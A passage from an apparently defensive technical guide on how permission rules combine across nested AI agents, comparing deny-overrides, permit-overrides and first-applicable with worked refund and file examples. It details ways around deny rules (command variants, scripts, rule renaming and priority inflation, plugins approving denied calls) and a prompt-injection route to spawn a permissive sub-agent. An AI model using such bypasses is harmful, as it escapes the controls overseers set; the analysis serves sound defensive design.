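The formula also shows that the set of permissions grows with each level. If the sub-agent's author adds a rule that allows fetching any web page, request E changes from "not applicable" to "allow". Deny-overrides therefore does not enforce attenuation by itself, because it preserves only the higher levels' explicit prohibitions. Closing this gap means requiring permission at every level.

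### How Claude Code does it

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. This resembles first-applicable, but Claude Code sorts the rules by effect rather than by the order in which people wrote them, so the outcome is the same as under deny-overrides. A rule's specificity doesn't affect this order. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. Likewise, a broad ask rule still applies when a narrower allow rule matches the same command.

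The order applies across all settings files. A denial in either a developer's personal settings or the project's settings overrides a permission in the other. No command-line option can lift an administrator's denial. A script that checks actions before they run can block a call that the rules allow, but if it approves a call, the deny and ask rules still apply.

Claude Code also applies the allow rules in someone else's project only after the developer accepts a prompt to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny and ask rules without this step, because they only restrict what the agent can do.

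According to Anthropic's documentation, a mod can sometimes approve a call that a deny rule refuses. A mod is an add-on that a user installs, and it may answer permission checks after the checking scripts have run. If the machine has settings managed by an administrator, or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, the call stays refused by default, though the organisation can change this. Without either, the mod can approve it. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as using the login, even when the machine has one stored. An unattended agent on an API key could easily lack both protections, so a company that relies on deny rules there should deploy managed settings or control which mods its agents load.

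When the operating-system sandbox is on, Claude Code by default doesn't prompt for sandboxed shell commands, even if an ask rule covers every shell command. This exception doesn't apply in plan mode or to ask rules for particular commands, such as `git push *`.

### Harmless work that a broad denial blocks

Request B illustrates the standard complaint against deny-overrides. S2 can never take effect, because W2 prohibits everything it allows. Such a rule is called a shadowed rule, and its author may not find out for some time that it has no effect.

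In the log, this appears as a run of denials from W2, all for paths inside the scratch folder, with no decisions from S2. But some over-blocking leaves no such trace. According to Anthropic, when a deny rule in Claude Code names a whole tool, the program removes that tool from the model's context. The model then can't call the tool, so there may be no denial to log, and the only symptom is unfinished work. Anyone looking for over-blocking should read the failed tasks as well as the denials.

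The fix is for W2's author to narrow it. Claude Code has a notation for this in rules about reading and editing files. If a deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`, Claude Code blocks every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception applies only to rules from the same source, so a project can't use it to escape an administrator's denial. An exception also can't reopen a subfolder when a rule blocks the whole folder above it. Other ways to grant exceptions give some permissions priority over prohibitions, which brings risks.

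The safer way to narrow the rule is to keep the ban on "all files" and exclude the one folder known to be harmless. If W2's author instead replaced "all files" with a list of document folders, the next new folder would have no protection. OASIS gives an example of the same risk, in which an engineering department lets everyone except secretaries change source code. The department merges with another, where people in the same job are called administrative assistants, and those assistants gain access because nobody updated the rule.

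### One author who can stop everything

Suppose the sub-agent's author wants to ban refunds to employees but mistakenly writes "deny refunds". No permission at any level can override that rule, so every refund fails and the orchestrator accumulates billing complaints it can't resolve. Anyone who gains control of the sub-agent's file could cause the same stoppage on purpose.

This is a drawback of letting children tighten the rules, but it is usually worth accepting. An attacker who controls S1 to S4 can stop refunds but still can't get customer records past O1. A stoppage is also much easier to notice than a leak.

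The damage from a bad prohibition depends on which agents it covers. If a sub-agent's policy binds only that sub-agent and its descendants, the rest of the workflow can continue. If the system merges all rules into a common pool, one bad prohibition can stop every agent. Claude Code's project settings are closer to a common pool, and a newly downloaded project can include its own denials.

This failure is usually easy to identify in the log. Denials rise suddenly, come from the same rule, and block actions that worked the day before. An engineer can compare the time of the rise with the rule's change history. To prevent the failure, the system should record an author and a scope for every rule, and the company should replay a set of ordinary requests before it accepts a new prohibition. Claude Code also lets administrators ignore permission rules from every source but their own. This removes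 the risk from careless local authors, but if the company did the same with its nine rules, it would lose S4 and the sub-agent could read the payroll ledger.

### Denials that pile up with depth

Each level adds prohibitions and none removes any, so deep trees tend to block more legitimate work. Suppose each level wrongly blocks 5% of the actions a task needs, independently of the others. The share that gets through *n* levels is then 0.95ⁿ, or 86% for three levels and 77% for five. An agent in the third layer below the orchestrator may face five policies. With that many, a task that needs ten actions would avoid a wrong refusal only about 8% of the time.

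The 5% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because authors often forbid the same things, and overlapping bans block less than separate ones. But deeper trees still tend to block more, which is a reason to keep them shallow apart from speed and cost.

Stopping at the first denial makes this failure hard to diagnose, because the log shows only one rule when several may have matched. An engineer who fixes that rule then finds the request blocked by the next one. The system should therefore evaluate the remaining rules after a denial and record every match, even though the decision can't change. If two levels forbid the same thing, the lower copy is unnecessary unless the sub-agent also works under other parents that lack the ban.

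### Silence that counts as consent

No rule covers request E, so deny-overrides returns "not applicable" and the default decides. OASIS notes that many web servers treat that result as permission, and recommends denying the request instead. If the default is to allow, the company is protected only from actions that someone thought to prohibit. The log records any other action as allowed with no rule named beside it, so a weekly list of such entries is an easy way to find missing rules.

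A default denial has to sit outside the deny-overrides combination, either in a deny-biased enforcement point or in an outer layer of deny-unless-permit. If a tenth rule, "deny everything else", is added to the same list, deny-overrides doesn't treat it as a fallback. The rule matches every request, so it denies every request, including the ones that other rules allow.

### The same action in another form

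A denial can also fail because the enforcement point doesn't recognise the action. In an example from Anthropic, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

Claude Code catches many such variations. It splits compound commands and checks each part, including parts inside loops. It also removes common wrappers such as `timeout` and applies a deny rule even if the command starts by setting a variable. When a path goes through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), a deny rule applies if either the link's path or the target's path matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match. The stricter test for allow rules is sensible because mistakenly giving access to a file is worse than mistakenly blocking some work. In manual mode, Claude Code also asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command.

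Even so, a deny rule for a program doesn't block the same program when the agent calls it by its full path or inside another shell. A rule against reading a file doesn't stop a Python script that opens the file directly. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

W2 has this weakness if the enforcement point looks only for the `rm` command, because the sub-agent could delete a ledger with a short script. The enforcement log would contain no denial, and perhaps only an approved command to run Python. To discover the problem, someone would have to compare that log with a record of file changes. Adding more patterns helps a little, but it is better to enforce the rule at a point that every form of the action must pass through, such as the operating system for files or the refund service for refunds.

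### A denial that needs a missing fact

F is the subtlest failure. If nobody has marked the amount as required, O2, W1 and S1 all return "not applicable". With the current nine rules, this does limited damage because the permission and the limits both fail to match.

But suppose S1's author had simply written "allow refunds" and, reasonably, left the limits to O2 and W1. If a request arrives without an amount, O2 and W1 don't apply but S1 does, so the result is a clear permit and a deny-biased enforcement point lets the request through. The log would show a refund with an empty amount field, permitted under S1.

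Claude Code's rules on tool inputs behave similarly. Anthropic explains that a rule can deny calls that start a sub-agent with a particular model, but a call that doesn't specify a model never matches such a rule, even if the rule uses a wildcard for the value.

The fix in XACML is to mark the amount as required. O2 then returns Indeterminate{D}, S1 returns permit, and step 3 combines them into Indeterminate{DP}, which a deny-biased enforcement point blocks. The decision point can also report which fact was missing, so that the enforcement point can look it up and try again. OASIS forbids the decision point from reporting a fact as missing if the request already supplied it, so the exchange has to end.

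Where the fact comes from matters as much as whether it is present. OASIS describes a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. The person may be able to hide that fact through privacy settings, or the server that holds it may be down. An agent that fills in the fields of its own requests can also withhold facts, and an attacker steering it has a reason to leave the refund amount blank. The enforcement point should read the amount from the refund call itself and reject a call that has none.

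### The properties it keeps and loses

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, call a policy language safe if leaving facts out of a request can never gain access that the full request would not. Requests in a safe language only have to contain nothing false, while those in an unsafe language also have to be complete.

They proved that a simplified form of XACML, without obligations or indeterminate answers, is not safe. Their counterexample is a policy on access to a log, with one rule that denies doctors and another that permits everyone. A request that identifies the person as a doctor is denied, but the same request without the role is permitted. Their policy uses first-applicable with the denial listed first, and deny-overrides gives the same two results.

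Applied to deny-overrides, their properties come out as follows:

| Property | What it means | Deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | A request never gets two different answers | Keeps |
| Totality | Every request gets an answer, even if it is "not applicable" | Keeps |
| Independent composition | The result depends only on the request and each policy's own answer | Keeps |
| Safety | Leaving out facts never gains access | Loses |
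| Monotonicity | Adding a policy never turns a grant into a refusal | Loses |

With independent composition, an engineer who wants to know why a refund failed can check the request against the organisation's, workflow's and sub-agent's policies separately, then combine the results. Some logic-based policy languages don't allow this. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi give an example from one of them, Lithium, in which one rule lets students read a log and another lets non-students read it. If the request doesn't say whether Bob is a student, neither rule applies alone, but together they imply that Bob may read the log.

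A child tightens its parent's policy by turning a grant into a refusal, so any algorithm that lets S4 work must give up monotonicity. This loss is therefore not a defect for nested agents, though it also allows a careless author to stop the refunds.

Losing safety is more serious, and marking facts as required only partly restores it. In XACML, a fact can have several values. Suppose O1 checks outgoing files for the label "customer record", and a file should be labelled both "invoice" and "customer record". If the request lists only "invoice", the label field is present, so the evaluation succeeds. O1 doesn't match, and any rule that allows sending invoices will allow the file to be sent with the customer's details in it.

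## Permit-overrides: letting any permission decide, and safer ways to grant exceptions

Deny-overrides wrongly denies request B because S2 can never lift W2. Permit-overrides fixes this crudely, by allowing an action if any matching rule allows it, regardless of how many rules forbid it or who wrote them.

### The algorithm and the six requests

In the draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS defines permit-overrides using the same seven steps as deny-overrides, but swaps permit with deny and Indeterminate{P} with Indeterminate{D}. The decision point therefore returns a denial only if no rule permits the action and no rule that could have permitted it failed to evaluate.

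The table again assumes that the refund rules mark the amount as required. It ranks "ask" below allow and above deny.

| Request | Answers | Result | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund $250 | W1 ask, S1 allow | Allow | Ask |
| B: delete a file in the scratch folder | W2 deny, S2 allow | Allow | Allow |
| C: send customer records to the analytics firm | O1 deny, S3 allow | Allow | Deny |
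| D: read the payroll ledger | W3 allow, S4 deny | Allow | Deny |
| E: fetch exchange rates | None | Not applicable, left to the default | Refuse until someone has looked |
| F: issue a refund whose amount is missing | O2, W1 and S1 all fail | Indeterminate | Refuse until someone has looked |

Of the four requests that get a definite answer, only B gets the one the company wants. The sub-agent's author would understandably like this algorithm, because S2 takes a minute to write and works immediately, without anyone having to track down the workflow's author. But S3 is just as quick to write, and it lets customer records leave the company.

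Permit-overrides also handles approvals badly. For a $600 refund, O2 returns "deny", W1 returns "ask" and S1 doesn't match. Since "ask" outranks "deny" here, the system would ask someone to approve a refund that the organisation forbids.

Another problem arises when the software can't evaluate a permission. Suppose S3 applies only while the analytics firm's contract is current, and the contract database is down. O1 returns Deny and S3 returns Indeterminate{P}, which permit-overrides combines into Indeterminate{DP}. A permit-biased enforcement point would then send the records, even though the only rule the software could evaluate forbade sending them.

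Leaving aside approvals and failures, the sub-agent may do

*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ,

which is everything that any level allows. The sets of denials have dropped out of the formula. If the default is to refuse, the company could delete O1, O2, W2 and S4 without changing a single outcome. If the default is to allow, a prohibition matters only where no rule allows the action or asks for approval.

### Where people choose it on purpose

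Permit-overrides makes sense when everything is forbidden by default and a few trusted people grant permissions. This is how Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines, controls access. An administrator writes roles that list permitted actions, then binds each role to users or programs. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes permissions as "purely additive (there are no 'deny' rules)", so an administrator can find out what a program can do by adding up its roles. Removing a permission is harder because the administrator must find every role that grants it. *Using RBAC Authorization* also warns that a wildcard permission will cover types of resource that don't exist yet.

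Such a system keeps the monotonicity that deny-overrides loses. It is also safe when facts are missing, as long as no permission depends on a fact being absent.

But Kubernetes also controls who can grant permissions. *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that users generally can't create a role with more rights than they have, unless they hold a right called `escalate`. Permit-overrides doesn't include this check, so an agent system that copies only the additive rules will lack it.

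Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions, includes permit-overrides under the name ALLOW_OVERRIDES. Microsoft recommends it for policies that deny by default and allow explicit exceptions.

Emergency access is the other common reason to use permit-overrides. A hospital may hide a patient's record from doctors outside the treating team, but an emergency doctor with an unconscious patient needs it at once. A wrong refusal can do more harm than a wrong permission in this case, so a permission for declared emergencies should override the ordinary ban. HL7's *CodeSystem*, part of a health-data standard in trial use, defines codes for both permit-overrides and deny-overrides, so a rule-writer can choose between them.

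Even in an emergency, the hospital can use permit-overrides to combine only the ordinary ban and the emergency permission, then combine the result with all the other rules by deny-overrides. The company could treat W2 and S2 the same way. B would go ahead, and O1, which is outside the pair, would still stop C. However, if the sub-agent's author could later widen S2 to "allow deleting files", W2 would no longer protect any files, so the workflow's author has to control both rules.

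### What goes wrong in a tree of agents

Under permit-overrides, the loosest policy at any depth sets the limit for the whole tree. S3 applies only to the refund sub-agent, but the orchestrator can give that sub-agent the customer records and tell it to send them. O1 therefore doesn't restrain anyone who can get a task to the refund sub-agent.

Under permit-overrides, adding a sub-agent can widen what the tree can do but never narrow it. Suppose each sub-agent's policy independently has a 2% chance of containing a careless permission to send customer records out. With fifty sub-agents, the chance that at least one policy contains it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows with every added sub-agent.

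The problem gets worse if an agent can write its child's rules. The orchestrator has no permission to send customer records, but an attacker who hides instructions in a billing complaint could get it to start a sub-agent whose policy includes that permission. Under permit-overrides, that one permission is enough to let the sub-agent send the records, so the orchestrator has granted something it never had. Attenuation is meant to prevent this, but under permit-overrides it requires a separate check when the parent creates the child.

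O1's author can't rely on O1 without checking every rule below it, including any added later. The sub-agent's author can't tighten anything either. For example, W3 cancels S4, which was a sensible precaution against reading payroll.

These failures are also hard to notice. The decision point can stop at the first permit, so the log for C may show only that S3 allowed an upload. Nobody complains because the upload succeeds. A company that has to use permit-overrides should still evaluate all the rules and review a list of the actions that went ahead despite a denial.

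### Editing the parent's own rule

The simplest alternative is to keep deny-overrides and require the owner of a prohibition to write any exception to it. Microsoft chose this for its Agent Governance Toolkit, where a policy in one folder inherits rules from the folders above. A rule in the child policy can normally replace a parent rule with the same name if it sets `override: true`. But under Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a design decision record, if the parent rule is a denial, the toolkit drops the replacement, logs a warning and keeps the denial, whatever the replacement's priority.

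A team with a good reason for an exception must therefore get the organisation to change the parent policy. Microsoft accepts this loss of flexibility because a team's file could otherwise cancel an organisation's ban.

The warning helps whoever wrote the ignored rule. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 35*, an organisation forbids exporting personal data, and an application team adds a rule of the same name that allows exports. The engine ignores the team's rule and logs that it "attempts to weaken parent deny". S2's author would have learned from such a message that S2 had no effect, instead of having to work out why the scratch folder was full.

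But this protection has gaps because, according to Microsoft, the merge compares rules by name, so a child's permission with a new name joins the merged list like any other rule. By default, the matching rule with the highest priority then decides. A child's author could therefore override a parent's denial by giving a permission a new name and a higher priority. The engine in the tutorial prevents this by using deny-overrides.

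A child policy can also set `inherit: false`, which discards every policy above it. *Proposal* (Siddique, 2026), a draft design for these folder policies, gives an example in which the organisation's baseline denies shell commands. A sandbox folder sets `inherit: false` and allows every tool call, so shell commands run there. That may be fine for a sandbox, but the record's guarantee that no subfolder can weaken a root denial holds only if someone controls who may use the setting.

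### Deciding in advance what a child may change

Asking the parent's owner about every exception is slow, and some exceptions are predictable. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets a customer arrange its accounts in a tree and attach policies at each level. AWS's *Understanding management policy inheritance* describes three operators that a child policy can use on an inherited setting:

- `@@assign` replaces the inherited value.
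- `@@append` adds values to an inherited list.
- `@@remove` takes values out of an inherited list.

The parent can limit these with a fourth operator, `@@operators_allowed_for_child_policies`. The value `@@none` locks the setting, and no policy further down can reverse a limit. If two policies at the same level set different limits, children may use only the operators that both allow.

In one of AWS's examples, the root policy defines a label called `Project` and a list of accepted values for it. The policy locks the label's spelling but lets children append values. A department tries to change the spelling to `PROJECT`, which has no effect, but it successfully adds the value "Escalations - research". AWS says of this example that children can overwrite the values as well as append to them, but the policy shown allows only `@@append`.

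The main risk is the default, which lets children use the other three operators if the parent leaves out the fourth. In another of AWS's examples, the root policy accepts the values "Development" and "Support", and a department's policy replaces both with "Sandbox".

These operators also limit how a child can change a setting, but not whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser. Appending a folder to a list of protected folders tightens the policy, but appending it to a list of exempt folders loosens it. A single number, such as O2's $500 limit, can change only through `@@assign`, which accepts $5,000 as well as $50. If W2 had a list of exempt folders and let children append to it, the refund sub-agent's author could add the ledgers. For safety rules, the parent should specify the allowed values too, for example by letting each child exempt only its own scratch folder.

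AWS applies these operators to AI safeguards, but not to its authorisation policies, which limit what accounts may do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* explains how an organisation can impose a guardrail, a set of safeguards on calls to AI models, on every account below a chosen point in the tree. AWS's syntax guide shows that the policy sets the guardrail's identifier with `@@assign`. Under the general inheritance rules, a policy lower in the tree could therefore substitute a weaker guardrail unless the parent locks the identifier. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* also warns that a malformed identifier makes every Bedrock call in the affected part of the organisation fail.

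### Ranking one permission above one prohibition

C raises a harder case. Suppose the company's lawyers approve the contract with the analytics firm, and the organisation wants to release some records while keeping O1 for everything else.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) handle such cases with a separate rule that sets which rule takes priority. In their example, an organisation prohibits exporting regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A third rule ranks that permission above that prohibition. An agent without a credential, or with one from another issuer, still cannot export the data.

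Permit-overrides would let any permission win, but this ranking covers only one named pair of rules. If a sub-agent's author writes another permission to export data, the ranking gives it no priority. The ranking is also part of the policy, so a higher authority can control who may change it.

In their second example, a payments agent may make high-value transactions only with a treasury officer's approval. Joshi and colleagues want to prevent "authority creep", where people raise an agent's limits bit by bit until it has powers that nobody consciously granted. If the approval threshold is part of the policy, raising it requires a policy change that auditors can see.

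Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary allow-and-deny engines can't express the export policy. This seems too strong if only the decision matters. O1 could be rewritten as "deny sending customer records outside the company unless the agent has a waiver from the legal department", and deny-overrides would then give the same result. The separate ranking is more useful when different people own the prohibition and the permission, or when an auditor wants the exception to have its own name.

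The example policy is also too loose for a company to accept. It checks who issued the credential and whether the dataset is regulated, but not whether the credential covers that dataset, so one waiver would allow access to every regulated dataset. For C, the credential should specify the records, the recipient and an end date, and the rule should check all three.

So far this is a prototype that simulates the credential check by comparing the issuer with a trusted list. It doesn't verify a signature, so it couldn't detect a forgery. Decisions took under 10 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle. A nested agent system needs to let a lower authority extend a parent's rules without overriding them, but Joshi and colleagues still list how to do this as an open problem.

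### Temporary access through a separate group

An emergency exception should end when the emergency does, but people forget to remove permissions. MAPL, the policy language in *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), bans overrides because they would break its security proofs. Administrators instead create a temporary group with its own policy and a fixed end time, so the exception expires automatically.

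One example is an incident policy that extends the organisation's base policy and expires automatically after two hours, so no one has to remember to end it. It works only with a signed statement that the chief information security officer has approved it.

Under the ban on overrides, a MAPL policy can only narrow the policy it extends, so a group that extends the organisation's base can never lift O1. Adding the group's policy on top of the workflow's wouldn't help with B either, because W2 would still apply. The group's policy must replace the workflow's for those two hours. That would remove W2 but also W1, so the sub-agent could issue a $250 refund without approval unless the temporary policy repeated the requirement. Anyone who writes an emergency policy should therefore compare it with the ordinary one rule by rule.

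### Choosing a method for each exception

The methods differ in who can make an exception and in how much an investigator can reconstruct later.

| Method | Who can grant the exception | How it ends | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the parent's rule (Microsoft) | The owner of the parent policy | Someone changes the rule back, since rules have no expiry field | The deciding rule, the time and the chain of policies, plus a warning for each dropped override |
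| Let children change certain settings (AWS) | The child policy's author, within the parent's limits | Someone edits or detaches the child's policy | The merged policy, without the level that each value came from, and alerts if it is invalid |
| Rank a permission that needs a credential (Joshi and colleagues) | The issuer named in the policy | The credential expires, if the system checks its date, or someone changes the policy | The deciding rule, the credential's issuer and the policy version, but not the values of the request's attributes |
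| Create a temporary group (Rajagopalan and Rao) | An administrator, with the security chief's approval | Automatically, at the set time | Chained log entries that reveal later tampering |

None of these records is complete. For C, Joshi and colleagues' log would show that a compliance waiver was used, but an investigator would need another source to learn which customers' records left. Microsoft's method records the reason for an exception only if the person who edited the parent's rule wrote it down.

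For B, the workflow's author should edit W2. The exception is harmless as long as scratch folders exist, so an expiry date would only cause a failure later. A credential suits C if the company ever approves the analytics contract, because the lawyers make the decision and it covers particular records. A temporary group suits an outage when an engineer's agent needs unusual access for an afternoon.

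### Rewriting W2

The new rule could read:

**W2: deny deleting files, except files in the scratch folder that the system created for the agent making the request.**

The company keeps deny-overrides and a deny-biased enforcement point. In B, W2 no longer matches and S2 allows the deletion, so it goes ahead. In C, O1 still denies the upload, because the change to W2 does not concern customer records. The decisions on the other four requests stay the same, so all six decisions now match what the company wants.

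S2 is still necessary because narrowing W2 removes a prohibition but doesn't give anyone permission to delete. Another sub-agent in the same workflow can't empty its own scratch folder until its author writes a similar rule, and neither sub-agent can delete the other's files.

The enforcement point has to resolve a path to its actual location before it applies the exception, since `scratch/../ledgers/june.csv` starts with the scratch folder but points to a file in the ledgers folder. It should also treat moving a file as deleting it from its old location. Otherwise the sub-agent could move a ledger into the scratch folder and delete it there.

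In XACML, the workflow's author can also write the exception as a choice between two policies. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) defines an algorithm called on-permit-apply-second, which takes up to three policies and uses the first as a test. The second policy decides if the test returns permit, and the third decides if it returns deny or "not applicable". Here the test would permit only files in the requesting agent's scratch folder, the second policy would contain S2, and the third would contain W2.

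If the software can't evaluate the test, perhaps because the path is missing, the algorithm returns Indeterminate{DP} and the enforcement point refuses the deletion. O1 has to stay in an outer layer that uses deny-overrides, so that nothing in the second policy can override it.

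## First-applicable: letting order or priority decide

Rewriting W2 required its author's help. A company can instead leave the rules as written and put them in order. Under first-applicable, the software goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. If S2 comes before W2 and O1 comes before S3, the software deletes the scratch file in B and keeps the customer records in C, even though each request matches one allow rule and one deny rule.

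### How order decides

Let *x* be the answer of an earlier rule and *y* the answer of a later one. First-applicable combines them as

*x* ▷ *y* = *y* if *x* is "not applicable", and *x* otherwise.

Swapping the two can change the result, because deny ▷ allow is deny while allow ▷ deny is allow. Grouping makes no difference, so the software can combine the rules within each level first and then combine the results, as long as it keeps the order the same. In XACML, a rule that fails to evaluate also ends the search and makes the result indeterminate, unless an earlier rule has already matched.

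First-applicable can also combine whole policies, but only if a policy can return "not applicable". If the organisation's policy ends with its own default, it answers every request, and the software never reaches the workflow's policy.

Three related algorithms choose the winning rule differently:

- Last match wins: the last matching rule decides, so authors put broad rules first and exceptions after them.
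- Highest priority wins: each rule has a number, and the matching rule with the highest number decides.
- Most specific wins: the matching rule with the narrowest reach decides.

The last two need a way to break ties. Microsoft's *Chapter 4*, a tutorial on conditional policies, gives an example in which a security team forbids all agents to send email and a support team allows its own agent to do so. Both rules have priority 90, so the software follows whichever decision it received first, and the security team's rule wins only because of that order. Microsoft calls such ties fragile and advises against giving competing rules the same priority.

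"Most specific" can refer to the level a rule comes from or to the actions it covers. Microsoft ranks levels, from lowest to highest priority, as global, tenant, organisation and single agent, so the support team wins the email dispute. The name "organisation" is easy to misread because here it means a department inside a tenant. Someone who labels a company-wide ban "organisation" therefore ranks it above the rules of whole divisions.

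Ranking rules by how narrow they are doesn't always settle which one applies. *What is Policy Priority?*, a guide from the vendor PolicyLayer, describes one rule that denies charges above 1,000 and another that allows charges in pounds. A charge of £1,500 matches both, and neither rule is narrower than the other.

### The six requests, parent first and child first

The simplest orders follow the levels. "Parent first" means checking the organisation's rules, then the workflow's, then the sub-agent's, and "child first" is the reverse. The table again assumes that the refund rules mark the amount as required.

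| Request | Parent first | Child first | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund $250 | Ask (W1) | Allow (S1) | Ask |
| B: delete a file in the scratch folder | Deny (W2) | Allow (S2) | Allow |
| C: send customer records to the analytics firm | Deny (O1) | Allow (S3) | Deny |
| D: read the payroll ledger | Allow (W3) | Deny (S4) | Deny |
| E: fetch exchange rates | Not applicable, left to the default | Not applicable, left to the default | Refuse until someone has looked |
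| F: issue a refund whose amount is missing | Indeterminate (O2) | Indeterminate (S1) | Refuse until someone has looked |

Parent first gets B and D wrong. The mistake in D is more serious, because the sub-agent's author removed access to payroll and W3 restored it. Under this order, a child can't tighten anything its parent has explicitly allowed. Deny-overrides gives the same answers as parent first for A, B and C but also enforces S4, so it is better for these requests.

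Child first gets A and C wrong. It enforces the sub-agent's restriction on payroll but also lets the sub-agent's author release customer records. It also disables O2, although the results for the six requests don't show this. For a $600 refund, S1 doesn't match, and the next matching rule is W1, which requires approval for anything above $100. O2 comes after W1 and is never applied, so a person could approve a refund that the organisation forbids.

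### An order that gets all six right

The rules don't have to be ordered by level. Nine rules have 362,880 possible orders, but the order of two rules matters only if some request matches both and they give different answers. Five pairs here meet that condition: O1 and S3, O2 and W1, W1 and S1, W2 and S2, and W3 and S4. If every fact is present, the possible orders produce only 2⁵ = 32 different sets of decisions.

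One of those sets matches what the company wants in A to D and also denies the $600 refund. This order produces it:

O1, O2, W1, then S1 to S4, then W2, W3.

It also returns "indeterminate" for F and leaves E to the default, so a deny-biased enforcement point refuses both. It gets B right without the rewrite of W2 that deny-overrides needed.

Rules that no child may change come first in the order, followed by the child's own rules and then the parent's defaults. Whoever writes the parent's rules can then make each one a limit or a default without predicting every exception.

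However, W2 is now only a default. If the sub-agent's author widens S2 to "allow deleting files", the ledgers lose their protection, as they would if permit-overrides combined the two rules. The rewritten W2 would still protect them. A parent's author should put a rule in the last group only if it is acceptable for any child to cancel it completely. A rule about reading ledgers probably belongs there, but one about deleting files probably doesn't.

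### Reasons to use an ordered list

Exceptions are easy to write. To let an agent delete temporary files but no others, an author puts the narrow permission above the broad prohibition, and a reader can follow the logic from top to bottom.

A final "deny everything else" rule also works as a fallback, because the software reaches it only when no earlier rule has matched. Under deny-overrides, the same rule would block every request.

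The software can stop evaluating rules at the first match. This saves almost no time with nine rules, but it can help when a list has thousands or a condition requires a call to a slow database. The log also records the single rule that decided the request, although, as with deny-overrides, the software must keep going if an engineer wants to see the other matches.

Many administrators already know this approach. PolicyLayer compares it to firewall rules, which decide whether to let network traffic through. One team usually manages a firewall's whole list, but in a tree of agents several authors contribute rules, and some may never see the finished list.

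### How an ordered list goes wrong

The most basic problem is that moving a rule can change its effect even when its wording stays the same. Suppose an engineer sorts the hand-made order above by name, giving O1, O2, S1, S2, S3, S4, W1, W2, W3. S1 now comes before W1, so refunds between $100 and $300 no longer need approval. A reviewer would see the same nine rules in a new order. The log would show more refunds allowed under S1 and fewer requests for approval under W1, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

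Shadowed rules are the second problem. A rule decides only the requests that it matches and no earlier rule matches. If *M*ᵢ is the set of requests that the *i*th rule matches, the rule decides

*M*ᵢ \ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ … ∪ *M*ᵢ₋₁).

When this set is empty, the rule is shadowed. Putting the parent's rules first shadows S2, S3 and S4, and limits S1 to refunds up to $100. Software can check for shadowed rules before the agents run. Without this check, S4's author would have no sign that the sub-agent could read payroll until it did.

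The third problem arises when rules come from several files and nobody has agreed how to order them. Reading files alphabetically gives a repeatable order, but renaming a file can then change the policy. Priority numbers solve this only if all the teams use the same scale. If the organisation gives its prohibitions a priority of 1,000 and a team uses 5,000 for rules it considers fairly important, the team's rules override the prohibitions.

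Even a documented order can depend on facts unrelated to safety. In kgateway, software that routes network traffic, more specific policies usually take precedence over less specific ones, and older policies over newer ones, so deleting and recreating a policy may change which one applies. Operators can use a setting that gives the parent precedence if they need to keep its authentication or authorisation policy in force. agentgateway, which handles traffic for AI agents, lets a child's policy override the parent's for most purposes, but not for authorisation. In its example, a request must satisfy both the parent's rule and the child's. This seems sensible, since a child that changes a message header does much less harm than one that removes an access check.

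### A parent's denial in Microsoft's draft

The Agent OS Policy Engine is one of the open-source security tools that Microsoft presented in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). In the draft specification of 16 May 2026, policies are stored in a tree of folders. The engine collects the rules from each folder between the root and the action, merges them into one list, and sorts the list by priority. It applies the first rule that matches and doesn't evaluate the rest.

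In Microsoft's example, the root policy has a rule named `no-delete` that denies deletion at priority 200, and a subfolder has a rule of the same name that allows it at priority 300. The engine drops the subfolder's rule, as Microsoft's decision record on parent denials requires.

That protection depends on the rule's name. Under a literal reading of the draft, if the child's author calls the rule `dev-delete` instead, the engine adds it to the list, sorts it above `no-delete` and allows the deletion without evaluating the denial.

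The denial is still in the list, but it never applies. Its author can raise the number to 1,000, but a child's author can then choose 1,001, because the draft sets no upper limit.

This contradicts section 18.1 of the same draft, where Microsoft writes that "A deny from any source blocks the action," so a programmer can't follow both that section and the evaluation steps for this request. Microsoft made parent denials immutable to stop children from defeating them, which suggests that the denial should win. But the evaluation steps are more precise, so a programmer would probably follow those.

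The draft also offers deny-overrides for resolving conflicts between policies, but switching to it helps only if the engine first collects a decision from each policy. In its tutorial, Microsoft does this by evaluating the two policies separately and passing both decisions to the resolver. If the engine has already merged the rules and stopped at the first match, the resolver receives only one decision, and deny-overrides can't change it.

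An earlier design had a larger gap. In the pseudocode of Siddique's April proposal, a child's rule with the same name as a parent's denial stays in the list alongside it, and the software sorts both by priority. The child's rule at 300 would have won even without a new name. The May draft prevents this by dropping the child's rule when the names match.

Matching by name can also prevent a child from tightening a policy. Suppose W3 and S4 are both named `ledger-access`. If S4's author leaves out `override: true`, the engine drops S4 and the sub-agent can read payroll. If the author includes it, S4 replaces W3, and the sub-agent loses its explicit permission to read the other ledgers. S4 works as intended only if it has its own name and a higher priority than W3.

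### Cut-off parents, loose defaults and missing facts

When a child policy uses `inherit: false` to discard the policies above it, the folders below it lose those policies too. If the workflow's author used this setting to remove one inconvenient rule, every sub-agent in those folders would also lose O1 and O2.

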